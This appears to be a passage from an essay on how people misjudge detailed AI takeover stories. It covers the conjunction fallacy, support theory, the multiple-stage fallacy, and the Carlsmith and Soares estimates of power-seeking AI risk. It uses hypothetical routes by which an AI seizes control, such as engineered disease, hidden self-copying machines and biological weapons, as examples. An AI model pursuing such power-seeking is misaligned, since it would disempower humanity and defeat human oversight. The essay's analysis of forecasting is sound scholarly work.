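Some philosophers and psychologists think that people who commit the fallacy are giving a good answer to a different question. Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori (2008) proposed that people report how strongly the evidence supports a statement. For example, before hearing anything about Linda, someone might think there is a 2% chance that she is a bank teller and a 0.3% chance that she is a feminist bank teller. If her description halves the first probability to 1% and doubles the second to 0.6%, it is evidence against "bank teller" and for "feminist bank teller", even though "bank teller" is still more probable.

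Tentori, Crupi and Russo tested this idea in 2013. For example, when told that somebody had a degree in violin performance, people were more inclined to overrate "an expert mountaineer who gives music lessons" than "an expert mountaineer who owns an umbrella", although far more people own umbrellas than give music lessons. The degree is evidence that a person teaches music but not that they own an umbrella.

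Takeover stories could easily invite this mistake. Writers often start by asking us to imagine an AI far better at science than any human. Such an AI is much more likely than an ordinary one to invent a devastating new weapon, which makes a story about a new weapon seem to follow naturally, even though the invention may still be unlikely.

Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), suggest that people treat a statement as a report from a source who may or may not know the facts. A more detailed report can then deserve more belief. For example, suppose that in 1,000 cases someone tells you about Linda. She is a bank teller in 50 cases, and in 40 of those she is also a feminist. Half of your informants know her and tell the truth. The other half guess, and make any given claim one time in five whether or not it is true.

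If the informants say only whether Linda is a bank teller, 25 who know her and 100 who are guessing will say that she is. Only 5 of the guessers are right, so the report is true in 30 cases out of 125, or 24%. Now suppose they also say whether she is a feminist. Of those who know her, 20 will say that she is both. Guessers make both claims only one time in 25, which gives another 20 reports, and about one of these is right. The longer report is therefore true in about 21 cases out of 40, or 52%. A listener who hears it is right to be more confident than one who hears only "bank teller". She breaks no rule of probability, because the two listeners have different evidence.

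In everyday life this is a good reason to trust a detailed witness. It doesn't justify the error people made in the Linda experiments, where they were comparing statements on a page and had no informant to assess. It also isn't a reason to trust a detailed takeover story, because the writer has no inside knowledge of the future and can add as many details as he likes. Details that readers can check are an exception. Correct chemistry in a story is some evidence that the writer understands chemistry, and a mistake in it is a reason to trust him less.

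### Naming the routes

Writers who list several routes to a takeover aren't narrowing the claim in the way that an extra detail does. A list can still change people's estimates. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, argue that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description calls up a certain amount of support, written s, and the judged probability that A is true rather than B is

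s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B)).

Unpacking a description means naming specific ways the event could happen. According to the theory, this tends to increase the support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had forgotten and makes the others more prominent.

In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students estimated the chance that a death in the United States had a particular cause. One group gave an average of 58% for natural causes. Others gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for all other natural causes, a total of 73%. The true figure was over 90%, so naming specific causes brought people closer to it. But it also raised the estimates for unnatural causes from 32% to a total of 53%, when the true figure was under 10%. Unpacking a category into specific causes raised the estimates whether they had been too low or too high.

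People are also bad at noticing what a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. Some saw a version with three of the main causes missing. Going by the answers of those who saw the full diagram, this group should have assigned about 47% of failures to "all other problems", but they assigned only 14%. Someone estimating the chance of an AI takeover without any examples is in a similar position, because she has to think of every route herself. This is the best psychological argument for offering examples.

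The formula also covers examples of the opposite outcome. Suppose a reader's support for "an AI takes over" is 2 and her support for "people stay in control" is 8, so she judges a takeover 20% likely. A writer then names three ways for an AI to win, which doubles the first number and raises her estimate to 4 ÷ 12, or 33%. Next, a critic names some ways for people to stay in control, such as governments banning the system or engineers catching it while it is weak. If this raises the second number to 12, her estimate drops to 4 ÷ 16, or 25%. Both changes can happen even if she already knew everything on the two lists.

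Unpacking an event into examples can also make it seem less likely. *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) found in six studies that this often happens, especially when people would have thought of the examples anyway. A longer description is harder to take in, and people treat the difficulty as a sign that the event is improbable. Readers who already know the standard takeover stories might therefore find a list of them less persuasive than a one-sentence description of a takeover.

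### Three effects of a detail

Adding a detail to a takeover story makes the story less probable, or at best leaves its probability unchanged. Yet the same detail may make a reader think a takeover of any kind is more likely. That change is justified if the detail reveals a route the reader had overlooked, but not if it only makes a takeover easier to picture.

A hypothetical reader puts the chance of an AI takeover in the next fifty years at 5%. She has only imagined an AI seizing weapons by force. She then reads a story like Sable's, one sentence at a time. The numbers are invented.

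| What she has read so far | Probability of the story | Justified credence in a takeover | Credence she reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | – | 5% | 5% |
| An AI makes people depend on it and then takes control | 3% | 8% | 8% |
| It does this by spreading a disease and supplying the treatment | 1% | 8% | 10% |
| The disease seems like a mild cold and later causes cancer | 0.1% | 8% | 13% |

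The first sentence tells her about a route to takeover she had missed. She gives it a 3% probability, all from futures in which she had expected people to stay in control, so she is right to raise her credence in a takeover from 5% to 8%. The next two sentences describe particular versions of that route. Perhaps one in three takeovers through dependence would involve a disease, and one in ten of those would involve a disease that starts as a cold and ends as cancer, so the probability of the story falls to 1% and then to 0.1%. Neither sentence gives her a new reason to expect a takeover, but she is now picturing hospitals full of desperate patients, and her reported credence rises another 5 points.

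A different reader could justifiably react to a different sentence. Someone who was sure that people would never let themselves depend on an AI would learn little from the first sentence, because he wouldn't believe it. The disease in the second sentence might change his mind, since it explains why people would have no choice. The second sentence makes the story more specific, and so less probable than the first sentence alone, but it also gives him a good reason to take the general danger more seriously.

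Real readers have no third column to check against. They know only the number they end up with, and discovering an overlooked route can feel much like picturing a familiar one more clearly.

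## How detailed scenarios mislead readers and authors

About a year after he drafted the 2006 version of the nanotechnology story, Yudkowsky published a warning that seems to apply to it. *Burdensome Details* (Yudkowsky, 2007) argues that, because of the conjunction fallacy, we should expect futurists to produce "unconscionably plausible and detailed future histories" and people to accept large packages of claims because a few at the centre sound strong.

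His remedy is to lower a scenario's probability for every detail it adds. He measures the "absurdity" of a claim in bits, where each bit halves its probability. Suppose a president might or might not cut support to local governments (1 bit) and is very unlikely to support unwed mothers (4 bits). If the two are independent, doing both has an absurdity of 5 bits, or a probability of 1 in 32. People who commit the conjunction fallacy seem to average the two claims instead. The average is 2.5 bits, or about 1 in 6, which makes doing both look more probable than supporting unwed mothers at all (1 in 16).

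*Burdensome Details* also recommends asking of each detail, "How do we know this detail?" Its example is a story in which humanity fights a nanotechnological war after China refuses to abide by an international control agreement. How does the storyteller know it will be China? We can ask the same about item 2 of *AGI Ruin*. Yudkowsky has a reason for making his machines copy themselves, since the AI has to replace human industry. He gives much less reason to think they would hide inside human bodies and all strike at a set time.

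A commenter, Richard3, replied that writers of detailed scenarios usually mean "something like this will happen" and don't expect events to happen exactly as written. Many people struggle to connect a general warning about reckless experiments to anything specific, but they understand *Frankenstein*. The commenter added that the danger of making a point this way is that some readers will mistake the fictional details for the claim itself.

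### What the "lower bound" label can do

Logically, calling a story a lower bound answers Yudkowsky's warning. The writer claims only that an AI could do at least this well, so it doesn't matter that events are unlikely to happen in exactly this way. She doesn't need to know, for example, whether the AI would use diamondoid bacteria. But this answer covers only the details that the method could do without. If a plan has ten parts that must all work, each part still weakens the lower bound.

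Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, Hastings, gave an example of a detail that ought to make people more confident. Hastings used a 180-digit number, but a short one works too. If somebody tells you that 8,051 isn't prime, you may not be sure, but if they add that it is 83 × 97, you can multiply and be certain. A third commenter objected that the confidence comes from the multiplication, and that until you do it the longer statement is no more probable than the shorter one. That is right, and takeover stories have the same problem. A writer who offers diamondoid bacteria as a lower bound is offering something like the two factors, but hardly any reader is able to check whether the bacteria would work.

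The closest psychological evidence suggests that a writer can't rely on labels such as "lower bound" or "this isn't a prediction" to keep a story from affecting readers' beliefs. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, describe an experiment that Ross, Lepper, Strack and Steinmetz published in 1977. Participants read detailed case histories of psychiatric patients, then wrote explanations of why a patient might later have done some particular thing, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps. Those who had explained an event thought the patient more likely to do it, even though they knew the event was hypothetical.

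Readers of *AGI Ruin* don't write their own explanation of the outcome, but imagining it may be enough to make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory gave him a better chance than those who imagined a Ford victory. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they didn't predict a better record. In both experiments, students who also explained the event were no different from those who only imagined it.

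*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Some read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, and others read headlines about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but not less concerned about present harms. This suggests that even very short warnings can change what people say about AI risk. Because headlines contain almost no detail, the experiments don't show what a long story would add.

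Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether vivid takeover stories make people too worried. Such a test would need four groups. The first would read a plain statement that a superintelligence could take over, the second would also read a story like Sable's, and the third would read the story with a clear label calling it a lower bound. The fourth would read a dry list of the same events, to separate the effect of learning about a route from the effect of picturing it. Everyone would then estimate the probability of the story and of a takeover by any means. Until somebody does this, the belief that vivid stories make people too worried is a reasonable extrapolation from studies of elections, football and psychiatric patients, and the size of the effect is unknown.

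### Readers who multiply

Other readers are too dismissive and reject the conclusion because the story is improbable. But the chance that an AI will release exactly a dozen biological weapons in the middle of 2030 has very little to do with the chance that it will win in some other way. Offering several routes instead of one story doesn't necessarily help. As another comment on Yudkowsky's essay points out, the more often the word "or" appears in a theory, the more likely people are to say "Now you're just guessing", even though each "or" makes the theory more probable.

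A more sophisticated reader breaks the story into steps, gives each a probability and multiplies them. Yudkowsky argues in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that this method can make almost anything look impossible. In his example, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages in August 2015 that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each stage, and so about a 2% chance overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's original figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, while prediction markets gave him about 75%. Trump won the nomination.

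A single outcome can't refute a 2% forecast, and Yudkowsky grants that a low number may have been sensible in August. He objects to how Silver got it. Trump's probability of passing each stage should be conditional on his having passed all the earlier ones, and a candidate who has won the early contests and outlasted most of his rivals is stronger than Silver had thought. Yudkowsky adds that people forget there may be ways around a stage. They also tend to choose middling probabilities, so a motivated sceptic can get the answer close to zero by listing more stages.

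The arithmetic of a ten-step takeover story shows how much depends on this. Ten steps at 0.5 each give

0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001,

or 0.1%, while ten steps at 0.9 each give about 35%. Suppose a reader thinks, as in the earlier example with two premises, that the AI is equally likely to be strong or weak. This time a strong one gets through each step with a probability of 0.9, and a weak one with a probability of 0.1. Before the story starts, every step looks like an even bet, and multiplying ten even bets gives 0.1%. But if the AI gets through the first step it is probably a strong one, so the chance that it gets through the second is 0.82. For the third the chance is 0.89, and from then on it stays very close to 0.9. Her credence in the whole story should be

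0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 0.17,

which is more than 170 times the first answer.

Forecasters can find it uncomfortable to use the right conditional probabilities. To match the market price in March 2016, a forecaster had to give Trump about an 80% chance at one of the last two stages and 90% at the other. Yudkowsky points out how overconfident this would have sounded to anyone who had read about overconfidence. He also guesses that people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprising success than when they see one. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a wiki version of the argument, suggests that the error may be especially persuasive to readers who know about the conjunction fallacy. Those readers have learned to be suspicious of conjunctions, so multiplying many probabilities can look careful to them.

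Some critics object to the name "fallacy" because multiplying conditional probabilities is correct. Yudkowsky calls one estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example". Kaufman had broken down the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people in the hope of reviving them later, would work for someone who signed up. A commenter defended part of Yudkowsky's criticism, noting that Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, the commenter argued, the most likely reason would be that cryonics had become a big and successful industry, which would make most of the later problems less likely too. It would be very hard to adjust for this properly in each of about 30 steps.

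But other commenters found none of the three errors in Kaufman's work, and complained that calling something a fallacy lets people dismiss an estimate without saying what is wrong with it. One person who had taken part in a forecasting tournament recalled that its best forecasters broke questions into stages all the time. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, treats Yudkowsky's three errors as ways of getting a model wrong, which seems the fairest description. Yudkowsky's advice never to reason in stages goes too far, and readers who followed it would lose the best way to find out which premise of a takeover story they doubt.

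In *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, van Gelder (2016) discusses the claim that people also make the opposite mistake, failing to multiply probabilities when the events in a chain really are independent. He thinks Yudkowsky's analysis may help explain why. In everyday life, success at one stage is usually a good sign for the next, so a habit of not multiplying would often serve people well. The forum writer TFD describes a reverse fallacy for arguments that list many routes to an outcome, where a small overestimate for each route produces a large one overall. For example, ten independent routes at 10% each combine to 65%, but at 1% each they combine to less than 10%. TFD notes that people rarely calculate the combined probability in such cases, and instead say only that the case is disjunctive, which leaves the reader to overestimate.

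### Soares and Carlsmith

Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, is the best-known attempt to estimate the risk in stages. It multiplies six probabilities to reach about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, praised the report but thought 5% was much too low, and attributed part of the difference to the method.

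His argument is that somebody who tries to look reasonably uncertain will give each step something near 50%, and so will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ for n steps. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's report also contains a version with three steps:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan strategically and have advanced abilities.
2. Systems of this kind that would seek power against our wishes are much easier to build than safe ones, and still look attractive to use.
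3. Once in use, they disempower humanity.

This version also comes to about 5%. Soares observed that 5% is well between 1.6% and 12.5%, and worried that Carlsmith's numbers came mostly from the format.

The two versions are weak evidence for that charge, and may even count against it. If Carlsmith's estimate depended heavily on the number of steps, he should have got a noticeably higher answer with three than with six. (He might have adjusted the numbers to make the answers agree, in which case the estimate came from his overall judgement and not from the steps.) Soares gave the three steps 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, but his quick numbers for the six-step version came to 69%. He took this as a sign that he had made the same mistake himself. Still, that 8-point difference is much smaller than the gap between 5% and 77%. Both men multiplied three conditional probabilities for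 the same three claims, so most of their disagreement must be about AI.

Carlsmith replied, within the text of Soares's comments, that arguments differ in how many separate things they require. "You will win the lottery, and then lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you" requires several, so anyone estimating its probability should multiply. In other cases, one hidden fact makes all the steps likely, and a good breakdown lists that fact as a separate premise. For Trump, it might have been that he was a very effective campaigner. Carlsmith could think of a few such facts about AI, such as a fast jump in capability or general government incompetence. But he didn't see why the difficulty of making AI safe should have much to do with how soon AI arrives, and he thought three premises were too few for anyone to accuse him of adding unnecessary ones.

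Soares also proposed testing any estimate by writing out the opposing case in steps too. Suppose humanity will survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously. Someone who gave these 50%, 75% and 60%, numbers Soares didn't endorse, would put survival at 22.5%. If they also accepted Carlsmith's 5% for catastrophe, they would have 72.5% left over with no outcome to assign it to, so at least one of the two estimates must be too low.

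Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but replied that the three requirements aren't strictly necessary. People might survive a short timeline, or solve an easy problem despite a careless research culture. If they had, for illustration, a 30% chance of surviving when at least one of the three requirements isn't met, their overall chance of survival would rise from 22.5% to about 46%. By the same reasoning, a critic of takeover stories should check that the AI needs every step she lists.

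Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, made a related argument in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He wrote that breaking the question down in terms of avoiding a catastrophe biases people towards low estimates, compared with asking what it would take to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% by May 2022.

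*Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* quotes a blogger who thinks the case for doom is doubtful because it depends on several controversial steps. He contrasts this with Trump's nomination, where passing the first few stages made the rest very likely. The reply is that believing you have conditioned on the earlier steps doesn't mean you have done it well. Both points are fair, but anyone assessing a takeover scenario still has to say how much each step would change the likelihood of the next.

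### What writing a scenario does to its author

An author spends far more time with a takeover story than any reader does, and has to explain every step of it. *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviews experiments in which people became more confident in a possibility after explaining or imagining it. Koehler thinks this happens because explaining how something could be true means temporarily assuming that it is. While people assume this, they picture the problem differently, look for different evidence and interpret evidence in the possibility's favour, at the expense of the alternatives.

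Somebody writing a story in which an AI wins decides on the ending and then looks for a path to it. When a step doesn't work, she finds a way to fix the plot, whereas a neutral analyst might take the failure as a reason to doubt the ending. Explaining how something could be true can also make people more confident in it, and that confidence can last. Hirt and Markman cite a study in which people who had explained a theory about society were still more confident in it a week later.

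How easily a story comes to mind can affect even a careful writer's judgment. Carlsmith told Soares that when he tries to think how an AI might defeat everyone, nanotechnology and biotechnology often seem uniquely frightening, especially combined with nearly unlimited hacking ability. Without them, he said, "the stories get harder to tell". That could be because the other routes are less likely to work, or because they are messier and make poor stories. Carlsmith allowed for the second possibility by adding that methods nobody can think of now are plausibly the largest category.

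The political psychologist Philip Tetlock tested scenario-writing on some of the experts whose forecasts he could check, with one exercise on whether Canada would break up and another on the Japanese economy. The exercises were similar to the work of consultants who, in his account quoted by Econlib (2006), are paid to "stretch their conceptions of the possible" on behalf of businesses by building full stories about different futures. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* (Collins) gives the results for Canada. When asked simply whether the country would break up, the experts gave probabilities that added up to 1, as they should. When Tetlock split the outcomes into detailed scenarios involving elections, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of bitterness, the probabilities added up to 1.58 on average.

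In the Istanbul experiment, forecasters who gave a higher probability to a more detailed event might have learned something from the detail. Learning can't explain Tetlock's result, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't total more than 100%, whatever an expert learns. The experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories, had been his best forecasters, but they did worst here. Their probabilities totaled 209% on average. His "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, were less affected, perhaps because they didn't take the alternatives seriously.

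Correcting the total afterwards didn't repair the damage. To see why, suppose a fox starts by giving a break-up a 20% chance. After working through the scenarios, she gives those in which Canada breaks up a total of 60%, and those in which it survives a total of 149%. Scaling everything down to add up to 100% leaves the chance of a break-up at

0.60 ÷ 2.09 ≈ 0.29.

Her numbers are consistent again, but she now thinks a break-up is nearly 1.5 times as likely as she did at the start, although she has only imagined more ways it could happen. (These figures are invented, apart from the 2.09.) Tetlock's foxes tended not to return to their original answers either, and Collins reports that the exercise reduced their accuracy to the hedgehogs' level.

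Nobody has run such an experiment on people who write takeover stories, so we can only look at their records. The most embarrassing forecast is from 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20. He noted that in 1995 Drexler had been giving a ballpark date of 2015 for nanotechnology, suspected that the timetable had sped up since, and guessed "no later than 2010". He was badly wrong, despite having imagined the technology in great detail. But he seems to have reached his date by adjusting Drexler's estimate, not by adding up the steps of a story. Drexler, who had imagined the technology in far more detail than anybody, was also too optimistic, though by less. Imagining the technology may have made it seem close to Yudkowsky, but a young enthusiast's ordinary overconfidence would explain this one bad guess just as well.

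*AI 2027* is a better case because its authors published so much about their beliefs. The story has AI pass human level during 2027, which they said was roughly their mode, the single most likely year. Their medians, the dates by which they thought it 50% likely to have happened, were later. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when the scenario came out, and several of his co-authors had later dates. A person can think 2027 more likely than any other year and still give it only a 20% chance, but people who know only the title could easily think that the authors predict AI will pass human level that year.

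Kokotajlo has said that his estimate moved from 2027, when work on the scenario began, to 2028 by the time it was published. If explaining a scenario always drew its author towards it, his estimate should not have moved away from 2027. Other evidence reached him in the meantime, and he might have moved further without the writing. Still, this seems to be the only published record of an author's credence before and after writing a takeover story.

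Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the story's predictions for 2025. It estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the story, and that most of the other predictions were on schedule. This is a respectable result for such a specific forecast. We would expect progress to fall behind the story if the authors had talked themselves into believing it, but their median forecasts already implied a slower pace, so we can't tell from the grading which explanation is right. The grading also covers only the first months of the story, long before any AI takes control. Accurate predictions about data centres and coding assistants give little support to the story's later claims about a treaty between the two countries' AIs or about biological weapons.

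Psychologists have found that people who explain one outcome and then a different one lose much of their bias towards the first. Hirt and Markman found that the second outcome doesn't have to be the opposite of the first, because explaining any plausible alternative prompts people to think of others. Tetlock's experts also imagined alternatives, but his result may differ because he had them assign a probability to each of many branches, while Hirt and Markman's participants explained one or two outcomes and then judged the question as a whole. An author would probably do better to use Hirt and Markman's method and write a serious story in which the AI loses before estimating how likely it is to win.

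*AI 2027* does something like this by including a second ending in which people slow down and keep control of their AIs. But the two endings separate only in late 2027, after the leading AI has already become superhuman at research. Writing both may have made the authors less sure that AI would take over, but it can't have done much to make them question the date. Stories in which progress stalled in 2026, or in which an AI tried to take over and failed, would have tested other assumptions. The remedy may also help the most confident authors less. In the last of Hirt and Markman's three experiments, its effect depended on how plausible people found the alternative, and a writer who is already certain that humanity would lose may not be able to think of a plausible story in which it wins.
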